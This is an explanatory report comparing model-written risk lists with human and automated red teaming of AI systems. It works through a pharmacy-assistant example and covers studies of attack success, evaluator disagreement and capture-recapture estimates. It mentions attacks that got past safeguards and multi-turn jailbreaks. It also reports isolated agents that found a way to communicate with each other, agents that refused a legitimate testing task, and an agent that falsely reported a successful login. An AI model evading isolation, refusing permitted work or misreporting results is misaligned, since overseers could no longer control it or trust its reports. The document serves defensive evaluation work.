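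### Would better models fix this?

Much of this evidence comes from old models, and some of the causes should weaken as models become more capable. A model that reasons well about a design can work out a risk that nobody has written about. A model that can write a long list without repeating itself will also include risks beyond the most typical ones.

Similarity between models may be harder to reduce. The river metaphor made up 90.2% of the answers from 43 models in the original Hivemind data and 80.5% of those from the 15 newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. This small improvement may not come from greater ability, since the prompts differed slightly and most of the rarer metaphors came from five models that offered several options. Very capable models that learned from similar text and feedback could still miss the same risks.

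A more capable model also can't make up for facts missing from the system's description. It may ask better questions, and if the pharmacy gives it access to the code, it can check what the refill tool's account can change. But it is then inspecting the system instead of working from a description, and some failures appear only when the system runs.

A better model also won't settle disagreements about which harms matter most. The pharmacy might have to choose between a login check that protects people who share a home and a simpler process for elderly customers who struggle with passwords. A model can describe both harms well, but the pharmacy still has to decide how much weight to give each, preferably after asking the affected customers.

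## What does human red teaming establish that a list cannot, and what does it miss?

A human red team can demonstrate failures that a list can only suggest, and it sometimes finds one that nobody had thought to list. But it finds only the failures that its members' attempts trigger, and what they try depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to look for.

### How OpenAI organises a red team

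Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs red teaming with outside experts, which usually starts with something like a risk list. OpenAI's own staff choose the areas to test, using threat modelling, early test results, past problems with content policies and the uses they expect. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about what the risk is, who would cause it and who it would harm. So in practice, the choice is often between a list alone and a list followed by testing.

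The areas to be tested determine whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. The right mix of professions, ages, countries and languages also depends on the system. The pharmacy might want a security tester, a pharmacist and someone who orders medicines for a parent.

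OpenAI then decides which version of the system to give the testers. An early version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but later changes may make the results obsolete. The released product has all its safeguards, but the public is already using it.

Testers also get instructions that describe the product, its safeguards and what to focus on. OpenAI keeps these loose when looking for new kinds of risk and makes them more structured when it has specific threats in mind. The interface also affects how people test, because the product's own chat window leads them to behave much as customers would, while API access lets them run many tests quickly.

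After the testers record their attempts, OpenAI has to judge whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, someone must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. For example, a tester might play a daughter who has logged in to her father's pharmacy account, and the assistant might tell her which medicines he takes. The pharmacy may then discover that it has no rule about this and that its staff disagree about what the rule should be.

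OpenAI turns some of the testers' findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote more prompts modelled on the testers' prompts, and a classifier checked whether the system refused each forbidden request or rewrote it sufficiently. This makes it easy to test the next version for the same kinds of failure, but is unlikely to reveal new kinds.

### Each reply suggests the next attempt

A tester learns from a system's replies things that the writer of a list could only assume. Suppose a tester asks the pharmacy's assistant to refill a medicine that the doctor has stopped. The assistant refuses but mentions that an earlier prescription for a higher dose is still open. The tester asks for that one instead, and the assistant starts the refill. The description didn't say that the assistant could see earlier prescriptions, and hardly anyone would have listed the second request in advance,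 because it makes sense only after the first reply.

The number of possible conversations grows quickly with each message. If the assistant can react to each message in three noticeably different ways, a tester writing the fifth message could be in any of 81 situations (3⁴). A complete list would need an entry for each, while the tester only has to deal with the one that came up.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had the same problem when they used a model to write attack prompts in advance. The prompts didn't work as written, so the researchers switched to a method that revises each prompt based on the target's reply. The attacker was a model, so the advantage comes from seeing the replies and doesn't require a human attacker.

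This feedback can also narrow a search, because when an attempt works, the obvious next step is a variation on it.

### What only the running system shows

Red teamers can find out whether a safeguard works by trying to get past it, which can't be learned from a description of the system. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers found a type of request that got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images, and that OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. A list might well have correctly included the risk that people would try to get around these defences, but the engineers wouldn't have learned from it where the gap was.

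Features can also interact in ways that are hard to predict from a description of each one. During red teaming, GPT-4o, which can listen and reply in speech, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Someone listing risks beforehand could easily have included criminals using the model to copy voices, but would have been less likely to think of it copying a voice by accident during an ordinary conversation. OpenAI responded with safeguards and with tests that detect when the output departs from the preset voices.

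The same system may behave differently in another language. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming. One had seen a model answer whether long phone use affects eyesight. In English, it said that the user's vision would inevitably be ruined, and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it told the user not to worry and to carry on. The English answer exaggerated the risk and the Chinese one dismissed it, but a list based on a system description would probably have included only the general risk that quality may vary by language.

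Behaviour can also change over a long conversation. Another interviewee's research showed that a model may refuse a harmful request in a single message but answer it in the course of a longer conversation. A similar problem can arise in ordinary use. A tester can find out in a few minutes whether the pharmacy's assistant still takes a customer's pregnancy into account when she asks about a painkiller twenty messages after mentioning it.

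Running many copies of a system together can reveal further behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and cooperate during a test.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot under a variety of conditions before the release. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot used by some 40 million people in China. Within 24 hours of the launch, a group of users exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Tay posted offensive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline.

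Microsoft wrote that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Any list of possible abuses it had drawn up did not lead anyone to anticipate this one. Even a long list can leave a system exposed, because an attacker needs only one gap.

Microsoft had both listed risks and tested Tay, so Tay is not a simple argument for testing instead of listing. One likely reason the tests missed the problem is their purpose. Microsoft says it stress-tested Tay specifically to make talking to it a positive experience, which is different from trying to make it misbehave. Participants in user studies also tend to cooperate with the researchers, unlike the people who worked together to attack Tay. Microsoft's years of experience with XiaoIce came from a different country and platform, so they were weak evidence about what would happen on Twitter.

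One list item about users working together to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay post offensive messages could have prompted the company to test for it. A red team with no list might have found the vulnerability anyway. Microsoft concluded that it could not fully predict such misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. This is probably true, but Microsoft also had an interest in saying so because it had just made such a mistake.

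### Who the testers are

The choice of testers affects which failures a red team finds. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowdsourced testers mostly tested areas where attacks were easy, while subject experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

All 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only a professional could judge whether certain dangerous instructions were accurate. Nineteen tested only single messages, so they couldn't have found failures that develop only over a conversation.

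Their own judgement also limited which harms they tested for. One team building a set of prompts about social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Another interviewee concentrated on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections of prompts and often adopted their categories of harm.

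Most of the 22 were academics who build test collections and only three came from industry, so company red teams may work differently. OpenAI, for example, recruits scientists and other outside experts. Still, many companies test their products with public prompt collections, which have the same gaps. A team with these gaps might be very good at getting the pharmacy's assistant to break a rule in one message but never think of playing a confused patient who keeps changing the subject.

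### What the testers are told to look for

Instructions further narrow what red teamers look for. Feffer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. In some, people received little more instruction than to make the AI behave badly, while in others they received a single area of risk divided into detailed subcategories.

The researchers then tested how much this matters. They took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five models, or 22,500 in total. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't.

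The kind of harm named in the instructions affected an attack's success almost as much as the choice of model to attack. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between models. These factors would raise a starting success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

More precise instructions didn't reliably help red teamers. Against one well-guarded model, the success rate of attacks for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.3% when the instructions named one severe harm instead of the general category. Someone who saw only the second figure might think the model is much safer than it is.

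These effects are moderate, and the attackers were models, so people might respond differently. The examples and definitions also came with the original instructions, so other differences between the five sets may explain part of their effect. Still, if nobody asks a human red team to look at how the pharmacy's assistant treats caregivers, a lack of findings about caregivers is almost no evidence that they are safe.

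### What counts as a success

Testers may also disagree about whether an attempt has worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to write fake news. The model produces an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and notes that the story is false. An automated check that looks only for refusals would count this as a successful attack, but a person might say that the headline couldn't plausibly harm anyone.

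Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then ran eight automated evaluators from these papers on the same outputs. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the outputs by hand for comparison.

Evaluators differed widely on the 520 responses from Llama 3. The human annotator counted 26 successful attacks (5.0%). One evaluator counted ten (1.9%), mostly because it missed requests for misinformation. Another counted 40 (7.7%), but only six of these were among the annotator's 26. Most of the other 34 appear to have been refusals, which the evaluator flagged because they mentioned things like bombs. The human labels showed little difference between Llama 3 and Llama 2, but a researcher using the first evaluator would have concluded that Llama 3 was safer, and one using the second would have concluded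 the opposite.

The same judgements can give different success rates depending on the cutoff. When an evaluator rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% if only ratings of 5 did.

The study used two old models and a single human annotator, who could not check every factual claim, so the human labels are one reasonable standard among several. Although the eight evaluators disagreed, all of them found one of the two attack methods more successful than the other, by at least 58 percentage points. Small differences, such as a drop from 5% to 3% after an update, may mean nothing.

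People have trouble with these judgements too. One practitioner in the interview study was working abroad and struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country was different. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for keeping human judgement involved because red teaming still has no standard definition of success. For a product's owner, the transcripts are usually more informative than the success rate. The pharmacy, for example, can read ten conversations and decide for itself which would have hurt a customer.

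### Is red teaming for show?

The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues argues that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful output. There was no standard for what to disclose, so an outsider often couldn't tell what the testers had tried or what the company had changed.

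Feffer and colleagues object to companies and regulators who treat the fact that red teaming took place as evidence of safety. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and they propose questions to make it more useful, including what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing the problems.

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, agree that red teaming is not a panacea and call for externally specified thresholds and accountability for the risks that testers discover. They also give examples where red teaming led to changes in the product, such as the DALL-E defences and GPT-4o's imitation of voices. These are good evidence that the exercises weren't just for show, although OpenAI chose the examples and was unlikely to choose cases where it ignored a finding.

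Others doubt that red teaming works even when a company takes it seriously. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes critics who studied a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. They argued that red teaming cannot effectively assess the harms that arise when people use AI in society. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a transcript in which the pharmacy's assistant gives away someone's medical history shows a harm that could happen in ordinary use. The claim is much more plausible for slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, which testers are unlikely to observe in an afternoon.

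The same paper cites Anthropic's view of red teaming as a qualitative method that can lead to quantitative tests. The evidence better supports this more modest role. To tell whether an exercise was for show, one can ask what the company changed because of it and whether any result could have delayed the release.

### When software does the attacking

Automation is attractive because human red teaming is costly and can harm testers who spend their days with disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues add that as models become more capable, testers need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is.

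In 2022, Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a classifier pick out the offensive replies. The method found tens of thousands of them, far more than a small team could have collected by hand. But it could find only what the classifier recognised. Feffer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that such classifiers learn from existing data, which covers only certain types of offensive reply.

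*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for testing new applications. People specify what matters for the application, such as sensitive topics, regions of the world and kinds of task, and a language model then writes test prompts that cover many combinations of these. The result resembles a risk list that software can run. The method is good for breadth, but the prompts are written before the test begins, so they can't be adjusted to what the system does.

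Later systems can use the replies, as the attacker in the 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues did, so they share some of the human tester's advantage. People still have to write the instructions and check the results. The researchers had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their attackers' output.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most challenges, especially where systematic exploration helped. Manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. Users who automate their attempts may already be more skilled, which may explain part of the difference.

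### Professionals and AI agents on the same network

The strongest recent comparison comes from ordinary computer security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which uses a supervising model to hand out tasks to other models. They ran two versions of it and counted the first ten hours of each run.

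The score rewarded both difficult and serious findings:

score = Σ (technical complexity + severity)

Severity ranged from 1 point for a finding that was merely informative to 8 for a critical one. These are the results for eight of the 15 entrants that scored, with the number of valid findings worked out from the published percentages:

| Entrant | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total score |
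|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

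The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. This doesn't depend much on the scoring, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity or the number of valid findings. The professionals' ranking depends more on the scoring, since the person who came first overall would have been fourth on severity alone.

GPT-5 appears three times in the table, with very different results. The software around a model matters a great deal, so a poor result from one agent doesn't show that its model is a poor tester. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck early.

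People and agents also found different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine, but ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with the graphical interface. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that every professional missed. The professionals' browsers refused to open the server's page, whereas ARTEMIS works with text commands. ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the professionals did. In one, it reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

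The professionals differed from each other nearly as much. Together, the ten of them found 49 different vulnerabilities. Most found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that an eleventh professional would have found more. A company that hires one tester and fixes everything in the report has probably fixed only a small part of what ten testers would find.

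In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one with only the name of the machine. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint. It had only one attempt per flaw at each level, so the exact numbers mean little. But the results suggest that the agent could carry out the tests and often lacked information about what to look for, which a good list could provide.

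The version of ARTEMIS that placed second cost $59 an hour, close to the roughly $60 for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour but placed seventh.

Lin and colleagues tested a computer network, so their results may not apply to a chatbot, where failures often depend on tone, context or a customer's misunderstanding. Ten people are also too few for firm statistical conclusions, and the network's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models they tested are from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

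### Why fair comparisons are difficult

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human attackers with an automated search in 29 scenarios where the attacker had to get an AI assistant to do something its user hadn't asked for. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

People had an advantage in this comparison because it set everyone who tried a scenario, up to several hundred people, against one run of the software. If each of 100 people had a 5% chance of success, and their results were independent, at least one would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Nasr and colleagues expect that the software would also do much better with several independent runs.

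Compared with individuals, the search did better than two of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The third succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others, while software can spend the same effort on each.

Average success rates can also mislead. An open competition attracts beginners as well as experts, and some entrants submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average can make people look worse than a competent red team would be. Counting attempts can instead make people look better than software, because people write slowly and think between attempts, while software can make hundreds of attempts cheaply. In this study, the search used up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the best participant needed as few as 50. Software that needs more attempts may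 still finish sooner or cost less.

The most useful comparison for a system's owner would give both methods the same budget. The pharmacy could then compare what $10,000 of human red teaming and $10,000 of software would find in its assistant, including the cost of checking false reports. None of these studies made that comparison for a deployed AI system.

None of the studies described so far measured the overlap between a model-written list and a human red team's findings for the same deployment, though such a study may exist. They compared lists with other lists, lists with known risks, or testers with other testers. The pharmacy therefore can't learn from them what share of a red team's findings a good list would have contained.

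## How can lists and red teams be combined, and how much have both missed?

A system's owner can give testers a model's list of risks before they start, ask the model to look for gaps after they finish, or keep the two apart and merge the results. The order affects what the testers try and determines whether the owner can estimate how many risks both have missed. The most relevant experiments studied people brainstorming risks, not red teams attacking a running system, so the case for each order rests partly on argument.

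### Starting from the model's list

Testers' time is expensive and a list takes minutes, so it makes sense to write the list first. The pharmacy's assistant answers questions, looks up orders and starts refills, and it could fail in far more ways than a small team can try in a week. An item about a customer who leaves a chat logged in on a shared computer gives a tester something specific to try in the first hour. Such hints can help a lot, as they did when the AI agent ARTEMIS looked again for flaws it had missed. OpenAI's staff similarly choose areas to test before outside experts begin.

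Testers who are given a list may try only what is on it. If the pharmacy's testers have time for 60 serious attempts and the list has 30 items, two attempts per item would use up all their time. A tester who learned from a refusal that an older prescription was still open would have no time to ask for it, even if that request would have exposed the week's worst failure.

Zhou and colleagues tested how a starting list affects people's ideas. They divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Six teams received the sheet of 20 model-written risks described earlier, and five received the sheet of 20 risks from AI practitioners. Each team then filled in a Futures Wheel for a companion chatbot. This is a diagram with a topic in the middle and three rings around it, which people fill from the inside out by asking what would happen next. These are the average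 numbers of risks per team:

| | Teams with model-written risks | Teams with practitioners' risks |
|---|---|---|
| **All risks** | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third-order consequences | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| **Selected categories** | | |
| Human-computer interaction | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| AI system safety failures | 3.5 | 0.0 |
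| Privacy and security | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Teams that started from the model's risks wrote about a third more risks than the other teams, and all of the increase was in indirect consequences. But every team had a list, so the experiment doesn't show whether having a list is better than having none. The gap was about 33 risks across six teams, and one or two unusually productive teams could account for much of it. The researchers measured only the number and type of risks, so some of the extra ones may be far-fetched.

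The results also give some reason to worry that a list may narrow what teams look for. The model's sheet, unlike the practitioners', had nothing about deliberate misuse. Privacy and security was the only category in which teams with the practitioners' sheet wrote more risks than teams with the model's, but only by half a risk per team. Zhou and colleagues conclude that practitioners' lists often anchor people on well-known risks. If that is right, a model's list probably also anchors people, but on different risks.

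*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model's list can teach people to think of harms themselves. It describes a tool that works inside the programs people use to write prompts for new AI applications. The tool shows news about related incidents and has a language model suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. While designing it, the researchers interviewed ten Google employees. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts. In a later user study, 42 people tried the tool. Afterwards, they were better at identifying harms without it, and they thought more about end users and less about the model.

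This suggests that a red team could use a list for training. The pharmacy's testers could study a model's list for a different product, such as the bank's assistant, and then attack their own system without a list. They would get some practice in thinking about indirect harms, with less risk that the list would determine what they try.

Both studies measured people's ideas rather than the failures people found. A team with 21 ideas may find fewer failures than a team with 15 if the extra ideas are about slow social changes that nobody can test in an afternoon. A direct test would give the list to a randomly chosen half of a red team and compare what each half found on the running system.

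### Letting the testers go first

If the testers start without a list, it can't influence their first ideas, and the model can then work from their transcripts as well as the system description. The transcripts contain facts that nobody thought to include in the description. If one shows the assistant telling a daughter which medicines her father takes, the model can generate variations in which the tester makes the same request as a home-care nurse or a former spouse. It can also compare the transcripts with the description to find what nobody tested, such as refills at night.

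People seem to prefer this order. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI tool and some without. Six workshops covered a companion chatbot and four a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. In earlier design workshops, participants found it intrusive when a version of the tool added ideas without being asked. The final version, which used GPT-4.1, offered hints, grouped ideas and looked up related incidents on request.

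Teams mostly used the tool when they had run out of ideas or were running out of time. One participant said nobody in the team wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas. Another worried that the tool might steer the team away from ideas they would otherwise have had. A third noticed that people were less critical of the tool's suggestions when they were short of time, which is a reason not to wait until the last hour to use it.

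The tool's effect on quality depended on the system being assessed. For the chatbot, outside raters judged the risks from teams with the tool to be more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30). For the kidney system, neither rating differed significantly. This fits the earlier evidence that models add less where a task needs deep expertise, but ten workshops is a small sample, and a newer model might do better on the kidney system.

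Participants who used the tool for the chatbot also became more confident about assessing the chatbot's risks and more comfortable recommending it to a friend or relative. Yet they had worked only from a description, and nobody had tested or repaired the chatbot. Owners should be wary of the same effect, since a good discussion of risks can make a product feel safer without changing it.

Using the model after the testers also has disadvantages. Its suggestions may stay close to what the testers have already found, and they may come after the testing budget is spent. The pharmacy could avoid the second problem by reserving perhaps a fifth of the testers' time for checking the model's suggestions.

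### Keeping the two apart

In the third order, the model writes its list and the testers attack the system without seeing the list. Neither can narrow the other's search, and the overlap between the results gives the owner some indication of how many risks both have missed. However, some work is duplicated, and someone still has to test the listed items that the red team didn't try.

The pharmacy can get most of the benefits of all three orders by having the model write its list at the start and keeping it sealed until the testers have used about half their time. The testers record their findings up to that point, then open the list and test the remaining items. Finally, the model looks for gaps in the transcripts.

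This works only if the model and the testers are independent in the first phase. Whoever describes the system to the model shouldn't use the testers' notes, and the testers shouldn't ask a chatbot for ideas before they open the list. The second rule may be hard to enforce because many people now turn to chatbots out of habit.

### Estimating how many risks are still unseen

In an invented example, the pharmacy does this and the model's list has 30 distinct items. The red team has 18 findings before it opens the list. The testers then try every item on the running assistant and confirm 24, of which 9 match findings they already had.

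The list's precision is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Its recall against the red team's findings is 9 out of 18, or 50%. Together, the list and the red team found 24 + 18 − 9 = 33 different risks.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total, using a method called capture-recapture that biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, give the basic formula, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of animals in both:

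total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For the pharmacy, this gives 24 × 18 / 9 = 48 risks. The model listed half of the red team's findings, so its 24 risks are probably about half of the total. The pharmacy knows of 33 risks, so about 15 remain unseen.

| | Red team found it | Red team missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the model's list** | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| **Not on the model's list** | 9 | 15 (estimated) | 24 |
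| **Total** | 18 | 30 | 48 |

Only confirmed items belong in the formula. If the pharmacy had used all 30, six items that may not be real risks would have raised the estimate to 60.

The rule for matching items to findings has an even larger effect. A strict judge who accepted six matches would estimate a total of 72, with 36 unseen. A lenient judge who accepted 12 would estimate a total of 36, with six unseen. The pharmacy should therefore settle the matching rule before anyone counts matches, and could report the estimate under both a strict and a lenient rule.

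Chance matters as well when the numbers are this small. If all the method's assumptions held, the standard error of the estimate would be about 9:

√(24 × 18 × 15 × 9 / 9³) ≈ 8.9

The estimated total of 48 risks could easily be off by 17 or 18 in either direction, so the number of unseen risks might be anywhere from zero to a little over 30.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that all risks are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Suppose the assistant has 88 risks. The model and the red team each have a fair chance of finding any one of 48 of them, but neither can find the other 40. They could still produce the results above, with 24 confirmed items, 18 findings and nine matches. The formula would again give 48, because risks that neither can find don't affect the estimate, but 55 risks would be unseen instead of 15.

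The model and the testers are likely to miss some of the same risks. A system description that wrongly says a pharmacist approves every refill can mislead them both, especially if the testers work only during office hours. They may also have learned about the same well-known failures from the same public sources. Adding a second model wouldn't solve this, since models tend to give similar answers.

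Giving the testers the list first would make the problem worse. Suppose that 16 of their 18 findings, rather than nine, then matched the list. The formula would estimate a total of 24 × 18 / 16 = 27 risks, and the pharmacy would already know of 26. It would seem to have found almost everything, but only because the testers had used the list to decide where to look.

The estimate can also be too high. If the model lists mostly social harms and the red team looks mostly for security flaws, their findings will overlap little even when each has covered its own area well. With no overlap, the formula would require dividing by zero. The pharmacy could make separate estimates for different kinds of risk, but each would be based on only a few matches.

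Software engineers have long experience with these problems. According to Briand and colleagues, Mills proposed in 1972 that developers plant artificial defects in a program and use the share that testers found to estimate the number of real ones. Critics objected that planted defects were much easier to find. In a software inspection, several people read the same document and look for faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) traces the use of capture-recapture in inspections to 1992. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because software development doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They proposed a correction based on experience.

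Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents separately, so the researchers could combine the inspectors' results to simulate groups of different sizes. The typical estimate was too low, especially for small groups, and the researchers advise against using the method with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even one of the better versions was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, the versions they recommend had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

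The recommended versions allow some defects to be harder to find than others. One of them, the jackknife, treats items that only one person found as a sign that more remain. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors, it is:

total = items found + items that only one inspector found × (*k* − 1) / *k*

If four testers working separately had found 33 risks, and 16 of these had come from only one tester each, the estimate would be 33 + 16 × 3/4 = 45.

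A list and a red team are only two searches, half the recommended minimum. The pharmacy could get more by having its testers work separately at first and counting each one as a separate search. But no formula can account for a risk that every searcher is bound to miss, so the safest course is to treat the estimate as a rough minimum. Briand and colleagues point out that underestimating can do more harm than overestimating, because people stop looking too early.

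### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

The pharmacy can't tell from the number of unseen risks how many customers will encounter one. Fifteen unseen failures may together affect one conversation in a million, or one in ten. To estimate this rate, the pharmacy needs a sample of ordinary use. Suppose it examines 1,000 typical conversations and 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure is then about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

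An owner who repeatedly checks such an estimate and stops as soon as it looks good enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide an upper bound that stays valid however often the owner checks. The method resembles a series of bets. In a simple version, an owner who wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10% starts with a stake of 1. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. When the stake reaches 20, the owner can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. This takes 62 sessions if nothing new appears, but each session with a new kind of failure cancels the gains from about 12 sessions without one.

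Li and colleagues tried a more refined version on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a model had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%, which is a weak guarantee. It took so many partly because the chance started at only about 15% and fell slowly. Coarser categories would probably have required fewer sessions, but a "new kind of failure" would then have meant less.

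Red-team attempts can't simply replace the ordinary sessions, because testers don't behave like customers. The method also treats every kind of failure alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can rule out a failure too rare to appear in the sample, however much harm it would do. To find such failures, the pharmacy still needs people or models to think about what could go wrong and try to cause it.

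### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Once someone has named a failure, a small test can sometimes show how likely it is to occur in a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model can reply differently each time it gets the same request. A request may lead to 99,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. The researchers define a request's elicitation probability as the share of replies that show the unwanted behaviour.

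Small probabilities add up. If users send *n* requests with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each request has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, a test with 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of producing at least one, while a deployment with 100,000 requests has a 63% chance.

In practice, a few requests are much riskier than the rest. Jones and colleagues found that the risk of the worst request tends to grow predictably with the number of requests. If *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request expected among *n*, then approximately:

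−ln *p*(*n*) = *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ

They estimate *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The formula then predicts that the riskiest of 10,000 requests will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. It can therefore predict a risk at larger scale even when every request in the test appeared to fail.

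The researchers tested this with requests for how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-thousand problem, but not to set a precise limit. Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

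The method has three important gaps:

- **Someone has to name the behaviour first.** It can forecast how often the pharmacy's assistant will recommend a dangerous dose, but it can't reveal a failure that nobody has thought to measure. A risk list or a red team can supply the behaviours to forecast.
- **The simulated attackers didn't adapt.** They wrote their requests in advance, whereas a real attacker can learn from each reply.
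- **The later requests have to resemble the test requests.** If the pharmacy starts serving hospitals, a forecast based on questions from home customers may no longer apply.

Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because measuring all harmful answers would have taken a lot of computation. A smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a telltale keyword also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

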